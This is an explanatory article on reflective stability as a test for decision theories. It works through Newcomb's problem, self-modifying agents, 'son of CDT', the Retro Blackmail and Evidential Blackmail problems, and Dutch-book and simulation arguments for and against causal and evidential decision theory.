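# Reflective stability as a criterion for evaluating decision theories

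## What is a decision theory, and why might one want to replace itself?

A decision theory is an account of which option an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. The leading theories agree about most ordinary choices but disagree in some unusual cases, especially those in which someone has predicted the agent's choice beforehand. Roughly, a decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent who follows it, and uses it to decide which decision theory to follow, would keep it. Causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories, lacks this property in some cases, and a number of writers take that as a reason to reject it. Others reply that a theory can be right about what to choose even if, in unusual circumstances, following it requires becoming someone who chooses differently.

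### Utility, credence and expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The expected utility of an option is a weighted average, calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the option, then adding the results. According to expected utility theory, the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility.

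The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone who is about to take a long walk and has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8, the walker would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

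Many choices affect how likely an outcome is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student argues that he should not study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. The argument fails because studying makes passing more likely. Expected utility therefore has to use the probability of an outcome *if* the agent takes the option, and the two standard theories disagree about how to read that "if".

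### The evidential and causal formulas

In evidential decision theory (EDT), the probability of an outcome given an option is an ordinary conditional probability, meaning how confident the agent would be of the outcome on learning that it had taken the option. In causal decision theory (CDT), only what the option would cause matters. The two theories can differ because one event may be evidence for another without influencing it. For example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads again, though the first toss doesn't affect the second. An agent's own choice can likewise be evidence for something it doesn't influence.

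The philosopher David Lewis gave CDT a form in 1981 that makes the comparison easy. Let K stand for a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The agent is unsure which such hypothesis is true and has no power over the matter. For an act A, summing over all the hypotheses K:

**EDT:** value of A = Σ P(K | A) × U(A and K)

**CDT:** value of A = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

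P is the agent's credence, U is its utility, and P(K | A) is its credence in K given that it does A, which is P(A and K) divided by P(A). The formulas differ only in that the evidential theorist lets the act change the weights on the hypotheses, while the causal theorist holds them fixed. When the act is not evidence about K, the formulas give the same answer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) draws the same contrast using notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its EDT agent conditions on the act. Its CDT agent imagines intervening to set the act, then updates only what is causally downstream of it.

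The evidential formula is undefined for any act to which the agent gives probability zero, so the calculations below assume an agent who is not already certain what it will do.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Robert Nozick published a puzzle in which the two methods of calculation conflict, crediting it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in box B only if it expected the agent to leave box A. The contents of both boxes are fixed before the agent chooses.

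| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let dollars stand for units of utility. The evidential theorist reasons that taking one box would be strong evidence of a full box, and taking both would be strong evidence of an empty one:

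- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So under EDT, the agent should take one box. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

For the causal theorist, the box is by now either full or empty and the choice has no effect on which. Write p for the agent's credence that it is full. The same p goes into both sums:

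- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more for every value of p, so no belief about the predictor could change the recommendation. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines box B without a back and a friend behind it who can see inside. Whatever the friend sees, she knows the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both.

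Medical cases best show the appeal of causal reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The simplest version of EDT tells people who would enjoy smoking to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Causal theorists find this absurd, since abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer, and they regard one-boxing in Newcomb's problem as the same mistake. They concede that one-boxers tend to end up richer, but dispute that this makes one-boxing rational.

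### Choosing before the prediction

Now suppose the agent learns of the problem a day early, before the predictor has examined anyone. Yudkowsky imagines that people can make resolutions that carry themselves out, with no chance of reconsidering. A follower of CDT then has strong reason to resolve to take only box B. The resolution comes before the forecast and the predictor will detect it, so it *causes* the million to be in the box. Fixing a later choice in advance like this is called precommitment, or binding. The two theories agree on its value here, even though a follower of CDT who had bound herself would later wish she could take the other box as well as the full one.

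CDT favours binding oneself in some problems but not in others. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one to give up smoking in the lesion problem. She would accept the first and decline the second, because committing not to smoke has no effect on the lesion. Binding is worthwhile in Newcomb's problem because the predictor responds to what the agent is like at the time of the forecast, and a commitment made beforehand can change that.

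*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two kinds of binding. One is having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome a plan would have produced. The other is having the willpower to carry out whatever one has planned. Willpower alone does not help a strict follower of CDT who would like to one-box, because taking only one box when she reaches them would violate CDT, and she would no longer be a strict follower.

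That is one reason to consider a more thorough measure, which is to change the procedure itself. Self-modification is an agent's replacing the procedure by which it will make its later decisions. Yudkowsky's main example is an artificial intelligence that can rewrite its own source code, though he also has in mind a person weighing up different philosophies of decision. Let the agent's present procedure be: choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. The proposed rewrite keeps this rule and adds an exception, that on meeting Newcomb's problem the agent takes only box B. To keep the sum simple, let the predictor be perfect. The agent compares two acts that it could perform today:

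- Keep the present procedure: the predictor finds a two-boxer and leaves box B empty, and the agent takes both boxes. Value: $1,000.
- Install the rewrite: the predictor finds a one-boxer and fills box B, and the agent takes it. Value: $1,000,000.

CDT therefore recommends the rewrite at any price below $999,000. This calculation is purely causal. At the boxes, the agent had no influence over whether box B was full, so p was the same in both sums. A day earlier, the contents do depend causally on the agent, through the procedure that the predictor will inspect. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the causal values are $990,000 for the rewrite and $11,000 for staying put, the same figures the evidential theorist reached at the boxes.

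Yudkowsky attaches some conditions. The agent has to think about the matter in time, because a follower of CDT who first hears of Newcomb's problem when box B is already full or empty will take both boxes. The agent must also care more about the money than about its method. A causal theorist so proud of her clear thinking that no sum would tempt her to give it up would keep her procedure, but only because she put an enormous utility on keeping it. The calculation shows only that the agent prefers at least one other procedure to its own, not that this particular rewrite is the best one available.

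### The argument against causal decision theory

Turning a decision rule on itself is an older idea than the self-modifying machine. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in a passage that Meacham quotes, pointed out that choosing a method for a whole sequence of decision problems is itself a decision problem. A rule stated generally enough must therefore have something to say about it. It may favour a conflicting rule, or it may be, in Skyrms's word, "self-recommending". Yudkowsky's contribution in 2010 was to put the question in terms of algorithms and rewrites, and to use the answer as evidence about which theory is rational. Set out in steps, the argument against CDT runs:

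1. A correct decision theory would not recommend its own replacement.
2. Causal decision theory recommends its own replacement, for instance to an agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem.
3. So causal decision theory is not correct.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that one would expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of CDT has to dispute one of them.

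*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) makes the most direct case for premise (1). A decision theory sorts options into the rationally permissible and the impermissible. Suppose a theory sorts them correctly and classes using itself as impermissible. Then using it really is impermissible. But Pettigrew asks how it could be irrational to use a theory that is always right about what is rational. The theory might be too complicated for anyone to apply, but he sets that aside by considering only ideal agents, who always pick an option the theory permits. He treats permitting its own use as necessary but not sufficient for a theory to be correct, since a theory that permits every option would meet this condition and still be false.

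This reasoning may not hold when a predictor is involved. Pettigrew proves that expected utility theory passes his test in the statistician Leonard Savage's version, where the state of the world is independent of what the agent chooses, and he leaves the causal and evidential versions for later work. In his set-up, a decision theory is valuable only for the options it selects. In Newcomb's problem, the theory an agent holds also affects what the predictor puts in the box. A causal theorist can accept that the correct theory never selects a wrong option and still say that holding it may leave an agent poorer if someone pays people not to hold it.

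Premise (2) is the more technical premise. The rewrite calculation establishes it for one problem but doesn't show what a follower of CDT would become if it could design any successor. The corresponding premise may or may not hold for EDT, or for the updateless and functional theories, which their proponents designed so that an agent would not need to bind itself. If it holds for every candidate theory, the argument proves too much, because it counts against all of them. Some philosophers also hold that when a theory leads to trouble only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the missing ability is at fault, not the theory. If they are right, premise (2) would not count against CDT even if it is true.

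Most philosophers who object to the argument reject premise (1). Yudkowsky also thinks it is too strong unless it is restricted to certain decision problems. He imagines a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without weighing the consequences. Any sensible parent who could rewrite her decision procedure to choose this way would do so, but this hardly shows that weighing consequences is irrational. The premise therefore needs an account of which problems are fair, and causal theorists have long suspected that Newcomb's problem is unfair.

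Others would reject the premise even for fair problems. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that CDT advises its followers to change their ways, but do not regard this as a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory describes a similar position, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but still irrational to one-box. Whether that position is stable depends on whether the rationality of acquiring a disposition carries over to the acts it produces. It also depends on whether a decision theory is supposed to say what makes a choice rational or to serve as a method for making choices, since an account of what makes choices rational might be true even if nobody did well by deliberating with it. Causal theorists can also object that a follower of CDT wants to rewrite itself only before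 the prediction is made. Afterward, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less to the same agent than taking both boxes, according to CDT, and an argument that gives the earlier assessment authority over the later one may already assume its conclusion.

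## What would a causal decision theorist rewrite itself into?

The rewrite described so far adds one exception to causal decision theory (CDT), for a problem the agent can see coming. An agent free to design any successor would want something more general, since it can't list in advance every predictor it might meet. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) worked out which successor a CDT agent would choose. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. They asked because, if a machine that started out with CDT would repair its own faults, its designers would not need to find the right decision theory first.

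### The copied agent

Their example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that cares only about its own payoff is going to play once against an exact copy of itself:

1. At t=1, the agent may rewrite its decision procedure.
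2. At t=2, someone copies the agent, along with whatever procedure it now has.
3. At t=3, the original and the copy may each rewrite themselves.
4. At t=4, they play.

At t=1, the agent's choice causally affects both players. If the agent keeps CDT, both players will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the rewrite, both will cooperate, and the agent will get 2. The agent can't make the copy cooperate while defecting itself, because the copy is exact. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite.

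Now suppose the agent missed that chance. At t=3 the other player already exists, and nothing the agent does to itself will change the other player. Let p be its credence that the other player will cooperate:

- Rewrite itself to cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p
- Keep CDT and defect: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

The rewrite lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whatever p is, so the agent declines it. The copy reasons the same way and also declines, and each gets 1. Soares and Fallenstein object that this calculation ignores a logical fact. Two identical deterministic programs in identical positions can't choose differently, so if one accepted the rewrite, the other would too, and each would get 2.

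The agent wants the same things at t=1 and t=3, but at t=3 it holds more of the world fixed when it imagines acting otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences and its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Under CDT this target changes over time because more and more of the world passes out of the agent's causal reach. The agent can foresee this change at t=1, and by its own standards it should give up something to prevent it.

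### Son of CDT

To prevent the drift, the agent needs a successor whose target stays fixed. According to Soares and Fallenstein, CDT recommends at time t that the agent rewrite itself to always do what a causal calculation made at t would have ranked best. Decision theorists in this tradition call the result "son of CDT", and more generally use "son of X" for the procedure that a follower of theory X would install in itself if it could. Son of CDT needs no list of exceptions, because when it meets a predictor or a copy, it works out which behaviour would have caused the best results if built in at the time of the rewrite, and behaves that way.

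*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an Arbital article, gives an example with specific times. A causal decision theorist rewrites itself at 7am and later faces Newcomb's problem. Its successor takes one box if the predictor relies on a brain scan taken at 8am, because the rewrite affected what the scan found, but takes both boxes if the scan was taken at 6am. Likewise, the successor cooperates with a clone made after 7am and defects against one made earlier.

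At 7am, the agent writes in an exception for early scans because it considers only what the exception would cause. The 6am scan is over, so the exception can't alter what the predictor learns from it, and it secures the $1,000 in box A. But a good enough predictor could tell from that scan how the agent was going to rewrite itself, so it foresees the exception and leaves box B empty. An agent that planned to take one box in every case would find box B full. The agent would have a causal reason to leave the exception out if installing a new procedure prompted the predictor to look again, but that would be a different problem.

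The clock time is shorthand for a causal boundary. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. At any time after birth, CDT still recommends taking both boxes in this problem, so the agent would never rewrite itself to take only one. The same holds if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born.

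A human example shows how particular the boundary is. Suppose a woman follows CDT until she is 20, then turns herself into son of CDT. The following summer, she and some friends talk a lot about voting, and they pick up her new way of thinking. Years later, she has to decide whether to vote in an election that a bloc of like-minded people could swing, though one vote almost certainly could not. She will take into account her correlation with these friends, but not her correlation with the people she grew up with, who had the same teachers, even if they reason just as she does.

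Arbital summarises son of CDT as respecting correlations formed after the rewrite and ignoring those formed before it. This is slightly too broad, because a later correlation counts only to the extent that the rewrite brought it about. If the woman and her friends came to agree that summer only because they all read the same book, the correlation is new, but her rewrite did nothing to cause it, so a causal calculation made when she was 20 would give it no weight.

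### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed a problem called Retro Blackmail to show how much an agent can lose because of this boundary. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, known for her honesty and her skill at predicting programs, has the agent's original source code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after she gets the code but before she decides whether to release the virus. Both know this.

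If an agent would use this chance to make itself refuse all such demands, the researcher works this out from its original code. She then does not release the virus, and the agent loses nothing.

A follower of CDT doesn't use the chance. The researcher bases her forecast on the original code, and nothing the agent does to its present code can change what she finds there. Let q be the agent's credence that she will release the virus, with amounts in millions of dollars:

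- Leave itself unpatched, and pay if attacked: −100q
- Install the patch, and refuse if attacked: −150q

By this calculation, the patch does no good and costs $50 million times q. If the agent is certain of an attack, it should be willing to pay any sum below $50 million to avoid the patch, which explains Soares and Fallenstein's figure of $49 million. If it thinks an attack is only 50% likely, its limit is $25 million. An agent that paid $49 million to avoid the patch and then paid the ransom would lose $149 million. It would prefer this to losing $150 million, though an agent disposed to patch itself would have lost nothing.

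Son of CDT gives in to the blackmail too. Rewriting itself before the researcher obtains the code doesn't help the agent, because she reads the original version no matter when she gets it. CDT therefore never recommends this patch once the agent is running. If she were going to steal the agent's current code, a rewrite before the theft would change what she read, and CDT would recommend it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a machine starting from CDT would not converge on a satisfactory decision procedure. In their view, the agent would have to treat its choice as determining what every instance of its reasoning does, including the one the researcher examines. Updateless and functional decision theories take up this idea.

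### Is the cut-off a defect?

A causal theorist can say that the cut-off follows from causation and is not an extra rule. A vaccination at 7am protects against an exposure at 8am but not one at 6am, and nobody thinks this is arbitrary. In the same way, a rewrite at 7am can change what a later scan finds but not what an earlier one found.

The comparison with vaccination is imperfect, because how an agent rewrites itself at 7am is strong evidence about what a predictor saw in it at 6am, while being vaccinated at 7am is normally no evidence about what happened an hour before. But a causal decision theorist already denies that such evidence should guide action, which is why she takes both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. For anyone who accepts that reasoning, the 6am scan and Retro Blackmail are further cases of the same kind. They may show that the policy leads to larger losses than it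 first appeared to, particularly for software, since anyone who keeps an old copy of a program could exploit it.

Arbital also objects that CDT splits rationality into two subjects, one about how to choose and the other about the complicated procedure that a rational agent would try to force on its future self. Arbital compares this to a theory of belief that tells people to follow the evidence except on matters involving Fred from accounting, where they should believe whatever Fred says. The comparison seems unfair, because the exception for Fred has no rationale, while the boundary in son of CDT falls exactly where the agent's influence begins. A causal theorist also needs no second principle to derive son of CDT, since her one principle recommends adopting it when she can change herself.

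A more serious difficulty is that there are many sons of CDT. If two agents have the same beliefs and desires, but one rewrote itself at 20 and the other at 30, they will treat some predictions differently for the rest of their lives. Yet neither has a reason to rewrite itself again, since each still judges everything, including further rewrites, from the standpoint of the date it rewrote itself. Both agents are content with their procedures, even though the procedures recommend different choices in the same problem, so being content with a procedure isn't enough to show that it is correct.

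Two other complaints apply to son of X for any X. It is opaque, because anyone who wants to know what the agent will do must first work out what it will become. It also seems unmotivated, since a procedure with good reasons behind it would presumably have a name that didn't depend on X. One reply is that anyone who trusts X's decisions should trust its decision to become son of X, which is just one of them, and that anyone who distrusts X's decisions already has a problem before any rewriting.

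This is a good reply to someone who is willing to rely on X but nervous about its successor. It is weaker against a critic of CDT, because the disputed decision in Retro Blackmail is itself about rewriting. Someone who thinks it foolish to pay $49 million to avoid the patch doesn't trust CDT to make that decision, so the reply gives them no reason to trust CDT's successor.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

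Causal decision theorists can say that their agent loses nothing by its choice in Newcomb's problem and gets less only because the predictor left it less. In response, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a problem in which the agent could decline to buy and lose nothing, but CDT recommends a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

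Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average and he loses $0.25. CDT nonetheless tells him to buy. Let p1 and p2 be his credences that she predicted he would buy B1 or B2, and p0 his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. A box is full if she predicted anything other than its purchase:

- Probability that B1 is full: p0 + p2
- Probability that B2 is full: p0 + p1

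The three credences add up to 1, so these two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, and at least one of them must be one half or more. The buyer can't affect yesterday's prediction, so under CDT the probabilities are the same whichever option he considers. For at least one box, his expected gain from buying is therefore 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more. Declining gains him nothing, so he buys. Once he sees which box he has chosen, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

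The seller doesn't have to be very good at predicting. If she can tell which box he will take with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by putting more than $2 but less than $2/(1 − 2ε) in the other. At 75% accuracy, the amount must be between $2 and $4.

A causal theorist might deny that the buyer's expected loss is real, since the two theories disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating it. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a stage at which the buyer expects the loss even when he calculates it using CDT. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose $0.25. Following CDT, he pays the $0.20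 to avoid the larger loss. He has lost money for certain, when he could have refused on both days and lost nothing.

A Dutch book is a set of deals that guarantees a loss. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility rely on Dutch books, so causal theorists would need a reason to accept those arguments and dismiss this one.

CDT's assessments on Monday and Tuesday differ only because it treats a present choice differently from a future one. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can defend CDT's change of mind by saying that the agent lost control over box B when the prediction was made. That usual defence doesn't apply here, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The $0.20 payment doesn't result from using CDT on Monday either, since a follower of EDT who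 knew that he would be using CDT on Tuesday would also pay it.

Rewriting himself would help the buyer only if he did it before the prediction. If he rewrote himself on Monday, he could no longer affect Sunday's prediction, so a causal calculation would still value buying one of the boxes at $0.50 or more. He would turn down the cancellation, bind himself to buy, and lose $0.25 on average, five cents more than if he couldn't bind himself. On Saturday, buying either box has a causal value of −$0.25 and buying nothing has a value of zero, so he would make himself into someone who buys nothing.

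One could also revise CDT so that an agent always follows the policy it would have committed itself to earlier, whether or not it had the chance to commit. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. It avoids the certain loss, since refusing on both days is better than paying on Monday, but it still makes the bad purchase when there is only one decision. It also has to specify when the agent would have made the commitment. Suppose the commitment comes just before the first decision in the story. An agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines the agent on Friday, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem. Policy-CDT tells it to take one box, but only because the peppermint decision came before the prediction. Without that decision, the first decision would come after the prediction, and the agent would take both boxes. A machine that rewrites itself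 does so at a definite time, which settles the date of the commitment, but a theory of rational choice must justify the date it chooses.

Some causal theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that CDT still ranks it best once the agent is sure of making it. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he expects to buy B1, B2 looks better, and if he expects to buy B2, B1 looks better. If he expects to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, so buying either one looks better. He could make a profit by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict to choose between the boxes. But the seller can leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will use a coin, and then using a coin isn't ratifiable either.

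A more promising repair lets the buyer hold a range of probabilities instead of a single set. He judges each option by the probabilities least favourable to it, so neither box looks worth buying and he declines. The same rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their single-decision case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they accept that this version of the theory escapes it. Their argument therefore shows that the orthodox theory can recommend paying to avoid its own later advice, even when no prediction comes between the two decisions, but it doesn't refute every theory on which only causal effects matter.

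### An agent that might be a simulation

All of this assumes that the agent knows it is the real one in front of the boxes. If the predictor simulates the agent, and the simulation has the same experiences, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent that takes this uncertainty into account would already choose the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, without rewriting itself.

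In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would take one box if it thought it equally likely that it was real or simulated, and cared in either case about what the real agent receives. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. The expected causal gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. With these prizes, any credence above 1 in 1,001 that it is the simulation would be enough to favor one-boxing.

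The same reasoning could lead the agent in Retro Blackmail to install the patch. If the agent is the researcher's simulation, installing the patch prevents the attack and saves at least $100 million. If it is real, the patch costs at most $50 million. CDT would then recommend the patch to any agent that believed it had more than a one-in-three chance of being the simulation. Where such beliefs are reasonable, some of the best examples no longer support the claim that CDT recommends its own replacement.

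Cooper and colleagues extend the idea to predictors and copies that track the agent only roughly. They assume that an imperfect predictor sometimes runs a simulation and sometimes guesses, and they divide the agent's credence among the places where it might be. They prove that if the behaviour of the predictors and copies varies smoothly with the agent's policy, the policy that is best in advance is always ratifiable for a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about its own location. "Best in advance" is meant in the evidential sense, in which the agent's policy counts as evidence about everything correlated with it.

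Unfortunately, bad policies can be ratifiable too. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, who must make her choice twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can randomise, and the more likely she is to cooperate, the more likely Theodora is to do so on each occasion. Dorothea can model her twin as running three simulations of her each time and usually copying the majority. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she gives a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. Three policies are then ratifiable:

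| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected utility, judged in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy available, and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst. Both pass CDT's test because a CDT agent considers changing one choice while holding the others fixed, which amounts to checking whether a small shift in policy would help. At both the best and the worst policy, a very small shift makes almost no difference. An agent that settled on 36% would therefore find no causal reason to change, though it could have seen in advance that almost any other policy was better.

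The method also fails in some problems where a predictor's behaviour changes abruptly when the agent's chance of one-boxing crosses a threshold, because no reasonable beliefs about being simulated would lead CDT to the best policy. The proofs also require the predictors and copies to randomise independently of one another, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary.

A predictor who doesn't simulate anyone raises a further doubt. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is certain to act as the agent does, even a forecast in the predictor's mind. But a causal theorist who thinks a forecast is not a person will give no credence to being one. She would still take both boxes if the predictor worked only from her DNA.

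## Would an evidential decision theorist rewrite itself too?

When a predictor works from DNA, an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) takes one box without rewriting itself first. Taking one box is evidence about its DNA, and so about the prediction, however long ago the predictor made it. But the agent also takes account of everything it observes, and an observation can stop its choice from being evidence about the outcome it wants. If it can foresee this, it has reason to bind itself beforehand.

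Soares and Fallenstein mention EDT's instability in a single sentence, saying it arises "for similar reasons" to CDT's. A CDT agent's assessments change when something passes out of its causal reach, whereas an EDT agent's usually change when it learns something.

### When both boxes are transparent

The causal theorists Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. As before, the predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the agent sees that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate what EDT recommends:

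- One box: $1,000,000
- Both boxes: $1,001,000

If box B is empty, the agent gets $0 by taking only box B and $1,000 by taking both. Once the agent can see whether the money is there, its choice is no longer evidence about what box B contains, so EDT recommends taking both boxes in either case. The predictor foresees this, so the agent usually finds box B empty and gets $1,000.

The day before the prediction, the same agent would reason differently. Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, and let the agent be one that will do the same thing whatever it sees. (Meacham excludes agents that would take one box on seeing B empty and both on seeing it full, because no prediction about them could come true.)

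Binding itself to take one box is then worth $990,000 and staying free to take both is worth $11,000, the same figures EDT gives for the two choices in the original problem. EDT therefore recommends paying up to $979,000 to be bound. With an opaque box, the agent would have taken one box anyway, so the binding would have been worth nothing.

An agent that can't commit itself to a future choice may still be able to avoid information that would change that choice. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a Newcomb problem in which the experimenters will reveal the opaque box's contents unless the agent pays them $1. EDT recommends paying, because an agent that remains ignorant will take only the opaque box and very probably find the million in it. The agent would rather keep the dollar and commit its later self to taking one box no matter what it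 sees. Without that option, it pays to avoid free information because it foresees that it would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, traces this behaviour to a fact about conditional probability. In his version, box B holds either $10 or nothing, the other box holds $1, and the predictor is 90% reliable. Before looking, Mary values taking only box B at 0.9 × $10 = $9 and taking both boxes at 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. After looking, she will value taking both at $1 more than taking only box B, whatever she has seen. She can therefore foresee that more information will reverse her preference.

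An unconditional credence can't shift in a foreseeable direction like this. If Mary now thinks it 50% likely that box B is full, her credence after looking will be 1 or 0, and she must expect it to average 50%. Conditional credences don't obey this rule. She is now 90% confident that the box is full *if* she takes only that box, but after she looks, that credence will also be 1 or 0, with an average of 50%. On average, she will later value one box at $5 and both at $6, as a causal theorist with her beliefs would have from the start. CDT uses unconditional credences about how things depend on the agent, and Arntzenius shows that under modest assumptions its followers can't foresee a reversal that comes merely from gaining evidence.

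Arntzenius thinks such reversals are irrational. He argues that Mary should take the advice of a friend who shares her initial beliefs and values but has learned more than she has, even if the friend may tell her only what to do. Her better-informed later self is such a friend. An evidential theorist might answer that this friend would recommend both boxes whatever he saw, so his advice contains no information, and that people who act on it tend to find box B empty. That is a fair answer to Arntzenius, but it also gives Mary a reason not to let her later self use EDT, so a theorist who offers it concedes that EDT is not reflectively stable.

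### The Yankees and the Red Sox

An evidential theorist could still say that the predictor in transparent Newcomb pays people for being a certain kind of agent. No one does this in another of Arntzenius's cases, which Meacham sets out in detail. The Yankees and the Red Sox are going to play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. The agent must bet on every game:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Expected value |
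|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose. If the agent hears that it will win, it expects to gain $2 by betting on the Red Sox and $1 by betting on the Yankees. If it hears that it will lose, it expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. So EDT recommends the Red Sox every time. Over the series, the agent can expect to win once, lose nine times, and end up $7 down.

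A causal theorist ignores the announcement, backs the Yankees throughout, and can expect to finish $7 up. This assumes that she is unsure which bet she will place. If she were sure she would back the Yankees and then heard that she would lose, she would conclude that the Red Sox were about to win, and CDT would recommend switching.

The follower of EDT knows all this before the first game. It therefore values a policy of always backing the Yankees at $14 more than what it will actually do, and would pay nearly that much to be bound to the policy. It would pay the same to avoid hearing the announcements, since without them it would back the Yankees without being bound.

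### Evidential Blackmail

An agent that follows EDT can also lose a great deal to someone who controls what it hears. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, an artificial agent has invested heavily in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher, honest and able to predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends a message asking for $100 million, but only in one of two situations:

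- there is no scandal, and she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the message; or
- there is a scandal, and she predicts that the agent will refuse.

The message describes this arrangement. An agent that receives it can infer that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though paying has no effect on whether the scandal has already happened.

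The agent could have compared the two policies before any message arrived:

- Pay if asked: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million lost
- Refuse if asked: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million lost

The chance of a scandal is 0.4% under both policies, but the policy affects when the researcher writes. An agent that pays hears from her whenever the company is sound, which is nearly always, while one that refuses hears from her only in a real crisis. EDT therefore recommends, in advance, giving up as much as $99.6 million to be bound to refuse.

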